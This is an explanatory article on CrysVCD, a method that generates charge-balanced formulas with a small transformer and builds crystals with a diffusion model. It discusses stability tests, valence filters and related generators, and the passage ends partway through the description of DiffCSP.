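# CrysVCD, MIT's stability check for AI-designed materials

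## Stable crystals and the AI models that propose them

CrysVCD (crystal generator with valence-constrained design) is an AI method for designing new crystalline materials. A small language model first generates a chemical formula whose electric charges cancel out, and a second model then arranges the formula's atoms into a crystal. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two partner institutions presented it in the journal Nature Computational Science on 26 August 2026.

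The MIT News announcement, *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*, names nine authors. Mouyang Cheng, Weiliang Luo, Hao Tang and Bowen Yu are current or recent MIT students, and Mingda Li, Ju Li and Heather Kulik are professors there. Yongqiang Cheng works at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Weiwei Xie at Michigan State University. *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, a preprint by Cheng, Luo and colleagues, had already described the method in July 2025.

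Proposing crystals has become far easier than checking them. A large enough model can generate millions of candidates in minutes, but many of these could not exist as real materials, and the team estimates that checking takes roughly 90% of the computing. Proposed inorganic crystals already outnumber those that chemists have made by more than ten to one, according to Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*.

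### What a model has to specify

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern. The smallest repeating block, called the unit cell, is enough to describe the whole crystal. Cheng and colleagues write a crystal as M = (A, X, L), where A lists the types of atom in the cell, X gives each atom's position as fractions of the cell's edges, and L gives the edges' lengths and directions.

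The smallest cell of table salt, for example, is a slanted box with edges of about 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The box contains one sodium atom at a corner, position (0, 0, 0), and one chlorine atom in the middle, position (½, ½, ½). Copies of the box stacked in every direction form a grain of salt.

All three parts matter. Diamond and graphite have the same A because both are pure carbon, but their atoms sit in different places in differently shaped cells. Diamond is hard and transparent, while graphite is soft and black.

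### Valence and charge balance

When sodium reacts with chlorine, each sodium atom gives up one electron and each chlorine atom takes one. Chemists therefore assign sodium a valence (also called an oxidation state) of +1 and chlorine a valence of −1. In NaCl the valences add up to zero, so the formula is charge-balanced. In NaCl₂ the second chlorine brings the total to −1 for every unit of the formula. A solid cannot accumulate that surplus charge across trillions of cells. Under ordinary conditions the extra chlorine would escape as gas, leaving plain salt.

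A formula balances when Σ cᵢvᵢ = 0, where cᵢ is the number of atoms of one kind and vᵢ is their valence. Many elements can take more than one valence. Iron, for example, can be +2 or +3, so FeO and Fe₂O₃ both balance against oxygen's −2. *Data-Mining Element Charges in Inorganic Materials* (2020) covers 169,800 entries in a database of mostly synthesised crystals, and 84 of the 1,296 conceivable pairings of an element with a charge account for more than 90% of the reports. A fairly short table of allowed valences therefore covers most known chemistry, and checking a formula against it takes only simple arithmetic.

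Counting electrons by valence works best where atoms actually transfer them, as in salts and many oxides. In a metal or an alloy, the atoms share electrons freely, so the count loses its meaning. *MatterGen* (2023), which introduced the crystal generator of the same name, also advises caution because only around 40% of newly discovered materials are nominally charge-balanced, compared with more than 80% of those discovered a hundred years ago. A strict filter would therefore discard some real materials. Passing the filter also doesn't show that a material is stable, because a balanced formula fixes only A. Stability depends on X and L as well, and checking it requires an energy calculation.

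### Energy above hull

Atoms tend towards arrangements with lower energy, so a compound may be unstable if its atoms could release energy by regrouping into other materials. The energy above hull measures how much energy they could release.

In a simple example, the pure elements A and X are each assigned an energy of zero, and a known compound, AX, has an energy of −0.90 electronvolts (eV) per atom, which means that forming it from the elements releases that much. A model proposes a new compound, A₂X, with a calculated energy of −0.54 eV per atom. A₂X is lower in energy than its separate elements, but the same three atoms could instead form one unit of AX with one atom of A left over. Two of the atoms would then have an energy of −0.90 eV and one would have zero, for an average of −0.60. This mixture is 0.06 eV per atom lower than A₂X, and that difference is A₂X's energy above hull.

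The name comes from a plot of the energy of every known compound of A and X against its composition. A string stretched along the underside of the points would trace the convex hull. Compounds on the hull can't lower their energy by turning into other compounds, and every other compound lies some distance above it. The Materials Project, the database behind much of this work, draws such hulls from computed energies, and its guide, *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, warns that they hold for zero temperature and zero pressure.

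Checking only that a compound has lower energy than its elements, meaning that its formation energy is negative, is a much weaker test than comparing it with the hull, and authors sometimes confuse the two. Bartel, in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, counted 85,014 compounds in the Materials Project, each in its lowest-energy structure. About 55% of them have negative formation energies but lie above the hull. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026), a paper on another generator, counts a structure as thermodynamically stable if its formation energy is below zero, so its stability rates are not comparable with rates measured from the hull.

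A stability check needs a threshold for how far above the hull a material may lie. A₂X fails with a threshold of zero but passes with the 0.1 eV per atom used in the CrysVCD preprint. Some slack is reasonable because many familiar materials are metastable, meaning they persist even though a lower-energy alternative exists. Diamond, for example, is slightly higher in energy than graphite at ordinary pressure. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all inorganic solids seen in the laboratory lie within about 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, but that the proper cut-off differs between families of compounds.

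The hull also depends on which competitors researchers have found so far. Suppose someone later discovers A₃X, at −0.57 eV per atom. Two units of A₂X can turn into one unit of A₃X and one of AX, whose average energy is −0.68 eV per atom. A₂X's energy above hull therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.14, and it fails the looser threshold too, although the crystal itself hasn't changed. New competitors can only raise a candidate's energy above hull, so a low value is weaker evidence of stability for combinations of many elements, where few compounds are known.

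### Phonons and imaginary frequencies

The atoms in a crystal are always vibrating together in patterns called phonons. The frequencies of these patterns show whether the crystal would keep its shape after a small disturbance.

A crystal's stability is like that of a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position stands for the arrangement of the atoms, and the height of the ground stands for the energy. If the ball is at the bottom of a valley, a small push makes it roll back, overshoot and oscillate. If it is balanced on a ridge, it can stay there as long as nothing touches it, but the slightest push sends it down the side.

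*The Physical Significance of Imaginary Phonon Modes in Crystals* (Pallikara, Kayastha and colleagues, 2022) gives the energy change for a vibration as U = ½ω²Q², where Q is the distance the atoms move along the vibration pattern and ω is the frequency. In a valley, the energy rises with Q, so ω² is positive and ω is an ordinary number. On a ridge, the energy falls as Q grows, so ω² is negative and its square root, ω, is an imaginary number, called an imaginary frequency. Most software plots imaginary frequencies as negative values.

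A crystal has many vibration patterns, each of which moves its atoms differently. The crystal is phonon-stable if none of these movements lowers its energy. A single pattern that lowers the energy is enough for the crystal to distort, even if all the others raise it.

Researchers usually relax a candidate before testing it, which means a program shifts the atoms until the forces on them vanish. This doesn't guarantee stability, because the forces vanish at the top of an energy ridge as well as at the bottom of a valley, and a symmetrical crystal can stay on the ridge with nothing to tip it to one side. In *Crystoria*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran relaxation and phonon calculations on 2.65 million crystals from existing databases. About 99% kept their type of symmetry through relaxation, and 27% of those still had clearly imaginary frequencies.

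A material can exist even if a calculation gives it an imaginary frequency. Some of these frequencies are artefacts of the calculation. Pallikara and colleagues show one in a bismuth tin oxide that disappears once the calculation covers a larger block of the crystal. Others belong to materials that exist only when hot. Lead titanate has a cubic form above 763 kelvin, where heat keeps its atoms moving back and forth across an energy maximum. On cooling, it settles into a less symmetrical form with lower energy. A calculation at zero temperature would wrongly rule out the cubic form.

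The cut-off matters here as well, since tiny imaginary frequencies often reflect numerical noise. In *PhononBench*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the phonon stability of 133,838 crystals from seven AI generators. On average, 32% passed with a tolerance of 0.1 terahertz. The share fell to 19% at 0.001 terahertz and rose to 64% at 1 terahertz.

### Passing one test and failing the other

The energy test compares a crystal with competing materials that may have very different structures, while the phonon test considers only small shifts of the crystal's own atoms. On the energy landscape, energy above hull is the ball's height above the lowest point the atoms could reach by regrouping, and phonon stability depends on how the ground curves under the ball.

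A crystal can therefore pass a phonon test even when a mixture of other compounds would have much lower energy. Pang and colleagues found 339,576 crystals that passed their phonon test and lay more than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. Such a crystal may last indefinitely if the energy barrier to leaving its structure is high enough, though it can be hard to make.

The opposite case is a crystal that passes the energy test but is phonon-unstable, like a ball on a low ridge between two slightly lower valleys. Of the 980,560 crystals in the same collection that lay within 0.01 eV per atom of the hull, 19% were phonon-unstable. A crystal with an imaginary frequency can always lower its energy by distorting, so it is never the lowest-energy arrangement of its atoms. It passes the energy test either because the drop is small enough to fit within the threshold or because nobody has yet added the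 distorted version to the crystals it is compared with.

The tests do agree more often than they would by chance. The phonon-stable crystals had a median energy above hull of about 0.017 eV per atom, compared with about 0.038 for the unstable ones. But Pang and colleagues had already restricted the collection to low-energy crystals, nearly all from established databases, so their 19% failure rate should not be applied to generated crystals. The much lower pass rates that Han and colleagues measured are a better guide for those.

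### What the tests compute, and why phonons cost more

Both tests need energies and forces. The standard way to calculate them is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method. A researcher supplies the atom types, positions and cell, and the program approximates how the electrons are distributed around the atoms, then returns the total energy and the force on each atom. DFT is accurate enough to be useful but far from exact. Bartel reports a typical error of 0.034 eV per atom for the most common kind of comparison between compounds, about a third of the 0.1 eV threshold.

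A machine-learned potential is a neural network that takes the same input as a DFT calculation and predicts the same output without solving for the electrons. It learns from many finished DFT calculations and runs much faster. CrysVCD uses one called MatterSim, which its developers trained on 17 million DFT data points.

For the energy test, a program relaxes the crystal, computes one energy for the unit cell and compares it with stored values for the competitors. The phonon test takes longer:

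1. The program relaxes the crystal again, to a stricter standard, because leftover forces would spoil the result. Cheng and colleagues allow forces of up to 0.01 eV per ångström for the energy test and 0.003 for phonons.
2. It stacks copies of the unit cell into a larger block, a supercell, because neighbouring cells can vibrate out of step and a single cell cannot show this.
3. It nudges one atom by a small distance, computes the forces on all the others, and repeats this for every atom and direction that symmetry does not make redundant.
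4. From those forces it works out how stiffly each atom is tied to the rest, and from the stiffnesses it calculates the frequencies.

The supercell takes the most computation. Cheng and colleagues make theirs at least 20 ångströms long in each direction, so a cubic cell with edges of 5 ångströms must be repeated 64 times. DFT's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a single force calculation on just eight copies can take up to 512 times as long as on one, and one crystal may need dozens of these calculations. Machine-learned potentials reduce the computation, but according to *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026), they need larger supercells than DFT does for the frequencies to converge.

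Phonon data have stayed scarce as a result. Pang and colleagues cite an early DFT project that covered 1,521 compounds and later collections of about 10,000, when energy databases already held millions. In Han and colleagues' timings, a phonon test with MatterSim still took roughly a hundred times as long as generating a candidate. The test averaged 144 seconds per crystal, while DiffCSP, the generator that CrysVCD builds on, produced about 45 crystals a minute.

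MatterSim's speed also comes with some loss of accuracy, mostly in recognising unstable crystals. On a reference set of about 10,000 materials with DFT phonons, it recognised 95% of the stable crystals but only 75% of the unstable ones. In a batch that was half stable and half unstable, about a fifth of the crystals that passed would actually be unstable. A second version of DFT, checked against the first, caught 76% of the unstable crystals, so MatterSim comes about as close to DFT as two common kinds of DFT come to each other. Still, a phonon-stability rate computed with MatterSim is probably too high.

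### How a diffusion model generates a crystal

Most of these generators are diffusion models, a technique better known from AI image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to the atom types, positions and cell of known crystals in small steps, until nothing of the original structure is left. A neural network learns to reverse these steps one at a time. To generate a new crystal, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, typically about 1,000 times, until an ordered structure appears.

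The network learns what crystals in its training data tend to look like. It has no separate rule for charge balance and does not calculate energy. If most training examples balance, most outputs probably will too, but the network can still produce a formula like NaCl₂, whose charges don't balance. Researchers usually generate candidates first and filter them afterwards, using tests that take a lot of computation.

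Diffusion models can perform two tasks. In de novo generation, the model generates the whole crystal, producing A, X and L together from noise. DiffCSP and MatterGen can both do this. In crystal structure prediction, the user supplies the formula and the model generates only the atoms' positions and the cell. For ZrO₂, for instance, it generates positions for one zirconium and two oxygens, or a multiple of them. Chemists worked on this problem long before generative AI, mostly with search programs that tried many arrangements and computed the energy of each with DFT.

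Probability theory connects the tasks. The chance of generating a particular crystal factors as

p(A, X, L) = p(A) · p(X, L | A),

that is, the chance of picking the formula times the chance of picking that structure once the formula is fixed. De novo models usually learn the left-hand side in one piece. Cheng and colleagues split it, with a language model for p(A) and a diffusion model for the rest. The point of the split is that charge balance concerns A alone. A program can check it before the first denoising step, when rejecting a candidate costs almost nothing.

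The split cannot guarantee that a formula has a good structure. A structure-prediction model returns an arrangement of atoms for any formula it receives, even when every possible arrangement is poor.

### Four claims behind the word "stable"

Accounts of this research use "stable" for four different claims, and the two main sources on CrysVCD differ in their terms. The preprint reports 85% thermodynamic stability, meaning an energy above hull below 0.1 eV per atom, and 68% phonon stability. MIT News calls these same results "metastability" and "mechanical stability".

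A formula is charge-balanced if its valences add up to zero, which one can check without knowing the positions of the atoms.

A crystal is computationally stable if it passes the energy test, the phonon test or both, at stated thresholds. These tests approximate the behavior of a perfect crystal at zero temperature. Some groups run additional tests. For example, the paper on topology-stratified discovery also tests whether the structure survives at finite temperature.

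Computed stability is a surprisingly loose guide to whether a laboratory can make a crystal. Prein and colleagues give silica, SiO₂, as an example. The Materials Project lists 21 structures for it within 0.01 eV of the hull, but cristobalite, which they describe as silica's second most common form, is not among them. Bartel notes that chemists have made many thousands of materials that zero-temperature DFT calculations classify as unstable. Conversely, a low-energy structure may be hard to make because the atoms have no practical route into it or settle into a competing structure first.

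Prein and colleagues trained a model to score how likely a crystal is to be makeable, applied it to 4.4 million computed structures, and tried to make 24 of the best-scoring ones in the laboratory. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the 16 that the team could analyse matched the target. That is a good result for three days' work, but most of the successes closely resembled known compounds, and several had been made before. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a larger test set of 12,784 materials reported between 2019 and 2025, of which experiments have confirmed only 1.02%, though the rest may still be possible to make.

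Finally, a material is useful if it meets a need, such as carrying heat away from a chip, better or more cheaply than existing materials. A computed property is evidence of usefulness, but the calculation again assumes an ideal crystal. Real samples have missing atoms and impurities, and many valuable materials are alloys or solid solutions in which different elements share the same sites at random. Conventional DFT handles only fully ordered crystals, and MIT News reports that CrysVCD works best for solids with a highly ordered internal structure.

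## How CrysVCD writes a charge-balanced formula

CrysVCD's formula generator learns from formulas that label every atom with its valence. Crystal structure files usually don't list valences, so Cheng and colleagues first wrote a program to work them out. They applied it to MP-20, a standard training set of 45,231 Materials Project crystals with at most 20 atoms per unit cell.

### Labelling the training data

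The program relies on a table of allowed valences that the team compiled by hand. The table leaves out noble gases, lanthanides, actinides and other radioactive elements. For each remaining element, it lists the common non-zero valences in ionic compounds, such as +2 and +3 for iron. Elements that often appear in alloys also get a valence of zero.

The program then labels a crystal an alloy if every element in it has zero among its allowed valences, and assigns each atom a valence of zero. It treats any other crystal as an ionic compound and searches for non-zero valences that add up to zero across the formula.

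Magnetite, Fe₃O₄, shows what the search has to cope with. Oxygen has a valence of −2, so the four oxygens contribute −8 and the three irons must supply +8. If all the irons had the same valence, it would have to be +8/3, which isn't in the table. The program therefore lets atoms of one element take different valences, which gives four possibilities:

| Fe²⁺ atoms | Fe³⁺ atoms | Charge from iron | Charge from oxygen | Total |
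|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +6 | −8 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | +7 | −8 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | +9 | −8 | +1 |

Only the third row balances, so the program records magnetite as one Fe²⁺, two Fe³⁺ and four O²⁻, which is also how chemists describe it. For larger formulas, the program uses a breadth-first search, which extends every partial assignment by one step before taking any of them further. It also uses each element's range of possible valences to drop branches early if they cannot balance.

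Some formulas cannot be charge-balanced. *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation* (Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues, 2026) gives Mg₂O as an example. With magnesium at +2 and oxygen at −2, the charges sum to 2 × 2 − 2 = +2. Balancing the formula would require Mg⁺ or O⁴⁻. *Data-Mining Element Charges in Inorganic Materials* lists 18,197 reports of Mg²⁺ and none of Mg⁺, and 16 reports of O⁴⁻ against 694,430 of O²⁻. Cheng and colleagues remove MP-20 crystals with such formulas from the training data.

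Mixed valences make the search more permissive, since a formula that doesn't balance with one valence per element may balance with two. The team therefore added two rules against implausible mixtures. An element can't have both positive and negative valences in the same compound. If the table lists three valences for an element, the lowest and highest can't appear together.

Manganese, which can take valences from +2 to +7, illustrates the second rule. The three manganese atoms in Mn₃O₄ need a total charge of +8, which could come from two Mn²⁺ and one Mn⁴⁺ or from one Mn²⁺ and two Mn³⁺. The rule excludes the first mixture because +3 lies between +2 and +4. Chemically, an Mn²⁺ would tend to give an electron to an Mn⁴⁺, producing two Mn³⁺, a process called comproportionation. Lead has no common valence of +3, so Pb²⁺ and Pb⁴⁺ can coexist, as they do in Pb₃O₄, a real compound that Das, Ji and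 colleagues (2024) cite as an example in *Embedding human knowledge in material screening pipeline as filters*.

Both rules have exceptions. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, contains nitrogen at −3 and at +5, which the first rule forbids.

The length of the table also greatly affects how many formulas can balance. *Data-Mining Element Charges in Inorganic Materials* compares its own list of 84 element-valence pairs with a textbook's list of 367. The short list yields 27,073 balanced combinations of four atoms and the long one about 10 million. But the short list excludes some real compounds. It includes hydrogen only as +1, so magnesium hydride, MgH₂, would fail, although the same survey found more than 20,000 reports of hydrogen at −1. CrysVCD's table has 217 pairs, including the zero valences for alloys.

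### Generating a formula

The program turns each labelled compound into a sequence of items, each pairing an element and its valence with a count. Zirconium dioxide becomes (Zr⁴⁺, 1), (O²⁻, 2), placed between a start marker and an end marker. The model's vocabulary is the 217 element-valence tokens, the two markers and the counts from 0 to 20.

The formula generator is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It predicts the next item from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole formula is

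p(A) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) · …

where each a is one pair. Magnetite takes four predictions, one each for Fe²⁺, Fe³⁺ and O²⁻ with their counts and one for the closing marker. Cheng and colleagues report four or five steps for a typical formula.

A transformer works on numbers, so it first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Language models usually start with random embeddings and improve them during training on huge amounts of text. Cheng and colleagues had only 15,790 labelled compounds to train on. To make up for the shortage they built some chemistry into the embeddings, which are sums of three parts:

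h = h₁(element and valence) + h₂(electron configuration) + h₃(count).

The network learns h₁ and h₃ in the usual way. For h₂, the program looks up the nuclear charge, the number of electrons in each orbital and the number in the outer shell. The network learns only how to combine these values. The team took this idea from SpookyNet, a machine-learned potential.

The second part helps the network apply what it learns about one ion to similar ions. O²⁻ and S²⁻ are chemically similar and both have eight electrons in their outer shell, so their embeddings share some content from the start. Their nuclear charges, 8 and 16, keep them distinct. Fe²⁺ and Fe³⁺ have the same nuclear charge, 26, but have 24 and 23 electrons. With random embeddings, the network would have to learn from examples alone that these two tokens are related.

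The network follows the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but it has three layers, while the smallest GPT-2 has twelve. The team kept it small because a larger network could memorise such a small dataset. They trained one copy on alloys and another on ionic compounds. They also showed the network up to three reshuffled versions of each formula, since the order of the elements has no chemical meaning.

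To generate a formula, the network starts from the opening marker and adds pairs until it produces the closing marker or reaches ten items. Cheng and colleagues write that it samples the pair with the highest probability at each step, which, taken literally, would give the same formula every time. But in their speed test they sampled until they had 100 different formulas, so the choice must involve some randomness.

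### The filter and its limits

The network can still generate an unbalanced formula. It learns from balanced examples, so most of its output should balance, but it has no built-in running total of the charge. It also scores the next element and the next count separately. Suppose it has generated one Fe²⁺ and two Fe³⁺, for a total of +8. Four O²⁻ or eight F⁻ would balance this. But the count's score doesn't depend on which element the network picks in that step, so it could also generate four F⁻, which would leave the formula at +4.

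After the network finishes an ionic formula, a filter multiplies each valence by the number of atoms that have it, adds up the results and discards the formula unless the total is zero. The network has already generated the valences, so the filter doesn't need to search for them.

Cheng and colleagues describe their crystals as balanced "by construction", and MIT News writes that CrysVCD ensures that every design satisfies key rules about electrons. The guarantee comes from the filter, which checks each formula after the network generates it. Other systems also generate first and check afterwards, but CrysVCD checks before building the crystal. A different generator could block any pair that would make the formula impossible to balance, and so never produce an unbalanced one.

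The charge rule filters only ionic compounds. In an alloy every valence is zero, so the total is always zero and any mixture of the listed elements in any ratio would pass. Of the 15,790 labelled training compounds, 8,299 (53%) are alloys and 7,491 are ionic.

This is reasonable for true alloys, but the class also includes other compounds, because hydrogen, boron and carbon are among the elements allowed a valence of zero. The program sorts compounds into classes before it searches for valences, so it never tests the charge balance of a compound made only of these elements and common metals. Magnesium hydride, for example, can be described as ionic, with one Mg²⁺ and two H⁻. If magnesium is among the listed metals, CrysVCD would still treat the hydride as an alloy, and it would also accept MgH₅.

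Even for ionic compounds, the filter tests only whether the charges sum to zero. The two rules against implausible mixtures help determine the training labels, but the filter as Cheng and colleagues describe it doesn't apply them. The valences aren't passed to the structure generator, which receives only the elements and their counts. For Fe₃O₄, it gets three iron atoms and four oxygen atoms, with nothing to indicate that one iron has a different valence from the other two.

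### Does charge balance predict stability?

CrysVCD is based on the idea that balanced formulas are more likely to give stable crystals. The most direct evidence on this comes from SMACT (Semiconducting Materials by Analogy and Chemical Theory), an open-source program that many groups use to check generated formulas. SMACT accepts a formula if some combination of its elements' known valences adds up to zero. Its standard test also requires the elements that attract electrons more strongly to have the more negative valences. Like CrysVCD, it can exempt compounds made only of metals.

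Mastej and colleagues, who develop SMACT at Imperial College London, tested 10,000 formulas from each of six crystal generators. Each generator produced between 93% and 97% charge-balanced formulas, although none of the six uses valences. In the MP-20 dataset, 96.5% of formulas were balanced. DiffCSP, the diffusion model that CrysVCD builds on, had the lowest share of the six, 93.1%.

A balance filter can therefore help only a little. If half of DiffCSP's crystals were stable and all the unbalanced ones were unstable, removing the unbalanced ones would raise the stable share from 50% to about 54%. Any larger gain would have to come from choosing better among the balanced formulas.

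The same team then relaxed the generated crystals with a machine-learned potential and computed the energy above hull for 58,469 of them. With the most permissive table of valences, the median for unbalanced formulas was only 0.011 eV per atom higher than for balanced ones. The gap grew when the team accepted only valences that make up at least half of an element's recorded occurrences, with a median of 0.063 eV per atom for formulas that passed this strict test and 0.152 for those that failed. Of the formulas that failed, 65% lay more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, but so did 38% of those that passed.

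Common valences therefore predict stability much better than balance alone does. The permissive table has 490 element-valence pairs and the strict one has 81. CrysVCD's table has 217, though it covers fewer elements and includes the zero valences. Its table is therefore probably more informative than the 0.011 figure alone would indicate, but less informative than the strict test.

Stricter settings also reject more known compounds. In a test on perovskites, a family of ABX₃ compounds that includes many materials for solar cells and electronics, going from the most permissive setting to the strictest reduced the possible oxide and halide formulas from 11,091 to 781. Known perovskites rose from 5.4% of the accepted formulas to 29.4%, so the filter did concentrate the search on realistic chemistry. But the share of known perovskites it accepted fell from 91% to 35%.

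These comparisons show a correlation, but Mastej and colleagues also ran an experiment. They further trained Chemeleon2, an existing diffusion model, with a reward for each formula that passed SMACT's test. The share of its crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull barely changed, from 32.8% to 33.0%. About 83% of the formulas had already passed before this training, so the reward gave the model little to learn from.

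A graded reward, higher for more common valences, worked better and raised the share to 43.1%. But the model's output became less varied. The share of crystals absent from MP-20 fell from 71% to 63%, and more crystals duplicated one another.

CrysVCD resembles both versions of this experiment. Its filter is pass or fail, like the first reward. But the network behind the filter learns from labelled formulas which valences are common, and that is closer to the second. If the formula stage does improve stability, what the network learns about valences probably contributes more than the filter does.

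### Balanced formulas that are unstable

Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, tested how stable charge-balanced materials are when almost everything else about them is random. They picked known structure types from a catalogue of 1,783, filled them with three to five random elements, and kept the versions that balanced with common valences. They then ran DFT on 500 of these materials that were not in the Materials Project. Only 1.4% were on or below the hull, and the median was 0.409 eV per atom above it.

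The poor results are partly due to the structures, because a random structure type may not suit its formula. In a second test that reduces this problem, Szymanski and Bartel gave random balanced formulas to CrystaLLM, a language model that generates a structure for a given formula. CrysVCD also generates the formula and structure in separate steps, but it chooses formulas with a network that has learned which ones are promising. The stable share in the second test was 2.4%, and the median was 0.442 eV per atom.

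MatterGen, which generates formula and structure together, reached 3.0% and a much lower median, 0.188. Ion exchange, an old method that replaces elements in known stable compounds with chemically similar ones, did best, with 9.2% and a median of 0.085. These percentages use a threshold of zero, so they can't be compared with CrysVCD's 85%, which uses the looser threshold. But within the study, staying close to known compounds helped far more than charge balance did.

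*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, also found that charge-balanced crystals are often unstable. For most of the 12 generators it compared, more than 90% of the output passed a validity check that includes charge balance, but no generator had more than 1% of its output that was stable, new and free of duplicates. The benchmark also included 2,500 randomly assembled, charge-balanced crystals that a fast potential had screened for low energy. Of these, 97% passed the validity check, but only 0.1% were stable. The screening used the Materials Project's hull, while the benchmark's hull draws on about 5 million structures and so contains many more competitors.

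A charge-balanced formula may still be impossible to make. CsPb₄I₉ balances with Cs⁺, Pb²⁺ and I⁻, since 1 + 8 − 9 = 0. Das and colleagues doubt that anyone could make it, because each lead atom normally sits among several halide atoms and this formula has few iodines for its four leads. Whether the atoms can form a stable arrangement depends on their sizes and preferred surroundings, which are not part of the charge sum.

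Mixed valences raise a similar doubt. CsPb₂Br₇ balances only if one lead atom is +2 and the other is +4, and Das and colleagues question whether such a compound would be stable. More than 80% of their roughly 50,200 balanced candidates, drawn from 60 families of halides, needed mixed valences, and only 8,645 remained after they required a single valence for each element. CrysVCD allows mixed valences because real materials such as magnetite need them, so it also accepts many doubtful formulas.

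### Real materials that fail

Valence rules also reject real materials. Betala and colleagues ran SMACT on samples from a large database of computed crystals, and only about 83% passed. The rejected crystals included many mixed-valence compounds, alloys, and compounds of lanthanides and actinides. The team's more flexible test accepted 94.3%. *SymADiT* (2026), a paper on another crystal generator, reports that only about 90% of MP-20 passes SMACT's check and advises against relying heavily on the check. Mastej and colleagues got 94.6% on the same dataset with the same two rules, using a recent version of SMACT that exempts metallic compounds, so the result depends on the settings as well as the materials.

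SMACT's charge test gives every element a single valence, so it finds no solution for magnetite. CrysVCD's labelling program handles magnetite correctly, which is an improvement over the simplest filters. Both fail on other compounds, such as silver subfluoride, Ag₂F, a real material whose charges add up to +1 when silver is +1 and fluorine is −1.

The crystal is still neutral because its silver atoms share the leftover electrons, much as they would in a metal. A failed test means whole-number valences from the table can't describe where the electrons are. That is often a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the crystal can't exist.

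### Which materials CrysVCD covers

Cheng and colleagues report that their labelling covers 97.6% of the materials in the chemical space they kept. The search cannot account for the valences in the remaining 2.4%, and the team acknowledges that some of these materials could be valuable.

The figure refers to only part of MP-20. Researchers usually train on 60% of the dataset, or about 27,000 crystals, and CrysVCD's labelled training set has 15,790. If the team used the usual split, it left out about two in five training crystals, nearly all because they contain an excluded element. The preprint's discussion attributes the absence of lanthanides and actinides to MP-20, but according to its methods section, the team removed these elements when it compiled the table.

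CrysVCD cannot propose a formula containing neodymium or samarium, the lanthanides used in the strongest permanent magnets. It also leaves out molecular crystals, which are built from whole molecules, and two families of porous materials, zeolites (mostly aluminosilicates) and metal-organic frameworks (metal atoms linked by organic molecules). Many of these have far more than 20 atoms in their unit cell. Adding them would require suitable training data for the structure generator as well as a bigger table of valences.

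### CrystalGF, which adds symmetry

*A Generation Framework with Strict Constraints for Crystal Materials Design* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CrystalGF, which, like CrysVCD, runs a language model before a diffusion model. The user supplies a target property and either a set of elements or a full formula. If the user names only the elements, a language model generates their ratio. Language models also choose the crystal's space group, one of 230 possible types of symmetry, and its Wyckoff positions, the sets of equivalent sites that this symmetry allows. A diffusion model then places the atoms within those constraints.

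CrysVCD chooses the elements itself and checks their charges but does not fix the symmetry in advance, whereas CrystalGF fixes the symmetry and has no charge check. CrystalGF also uses far larger language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which its developers adapted from general-purpose models such as Llama and Qwen.

Almost 100% of CrystalGF's crystals matched the requested composition, compared with 84% to 90% for MatterGen. Its advantage on properties is less consistent. Huang and colleagues write that its crystals are more than twice as likely to meet a target, and this holds when the formation energy must be within 0.01 eV per atom of the requested value (6.8% against 3.3%). But for the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, CrystalGF succeeded 66% of the time and MatterGen 63%, with a tolerance of 0.05 eV.

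Symmetry is also much harder to get right than charge. CrystalGF's best language model chose the correct space group 67% of the time when given a full formula and 35% when given only the elements. The diffusion model then follows that choice strictly, even when it is wrong. CrysVCD can catch an unbalanced formula by adding up its charges, but no comparably simple calculation can detect a wrong space group.

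## How CrysVCD builds the crystal and learns stability

Once a formula has passed the charge filter, CrysVCD arranges its atoms using DiffCSP, an existing diffusion model that Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch with its published default settings. They then used the system to generate crystals, labeled each one stable or unstable with the machine-learned potential MatterSim, and fine-tuned the system on the labeled crystals.

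### From a formula to a crystal

CrysVCD first generates the formula A, then the positions X and the cell L, following the split p(A, X, L) = p(A) · p(X, L | A). The formula generator handles p(A) and DiffCSP handles p(X, L | A), so A stays fixed while DiffCSP runs.

The numbers in a generated formula count the atoms in one unit cell, so the formula generator also sets how many atoms DiffCSP places. Given one zirconium and two oxygens, DiffCSP can build cubic zirconia, whose smallest cell has three atoms. It can't build the form that is stable at room temperature, because that form's smallest cell has twelve atoms. For that, the formula generator would have to produce Zr₄O₈.

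Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Crystal Structure Prediction by Joint Equivariant Diffusion*, introduced DiffCSP to predict structures for known formulas. To make training examples, their program takes a known crystal and adds noise to its cell and positions. The cell at step t is

L_t = √ᾱ_t · L₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where L₀ is the true cell, ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The true cell fades out and the noise takes over.

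Positions need a different rule because a crystal repeats, so an atom that leaves the cell on one side re-enters on the other. DiffCSP adds noise to each position and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so an atom at 0.95 that moves by 0.10 ends up at 0.05. The network receives the atom types, the noisy cell, the noisy positions and t, and learns to predict the noise to remove. To generate a crystal, DiffCSP starts from a random cell and random positions and removes noise from both together, step by step.

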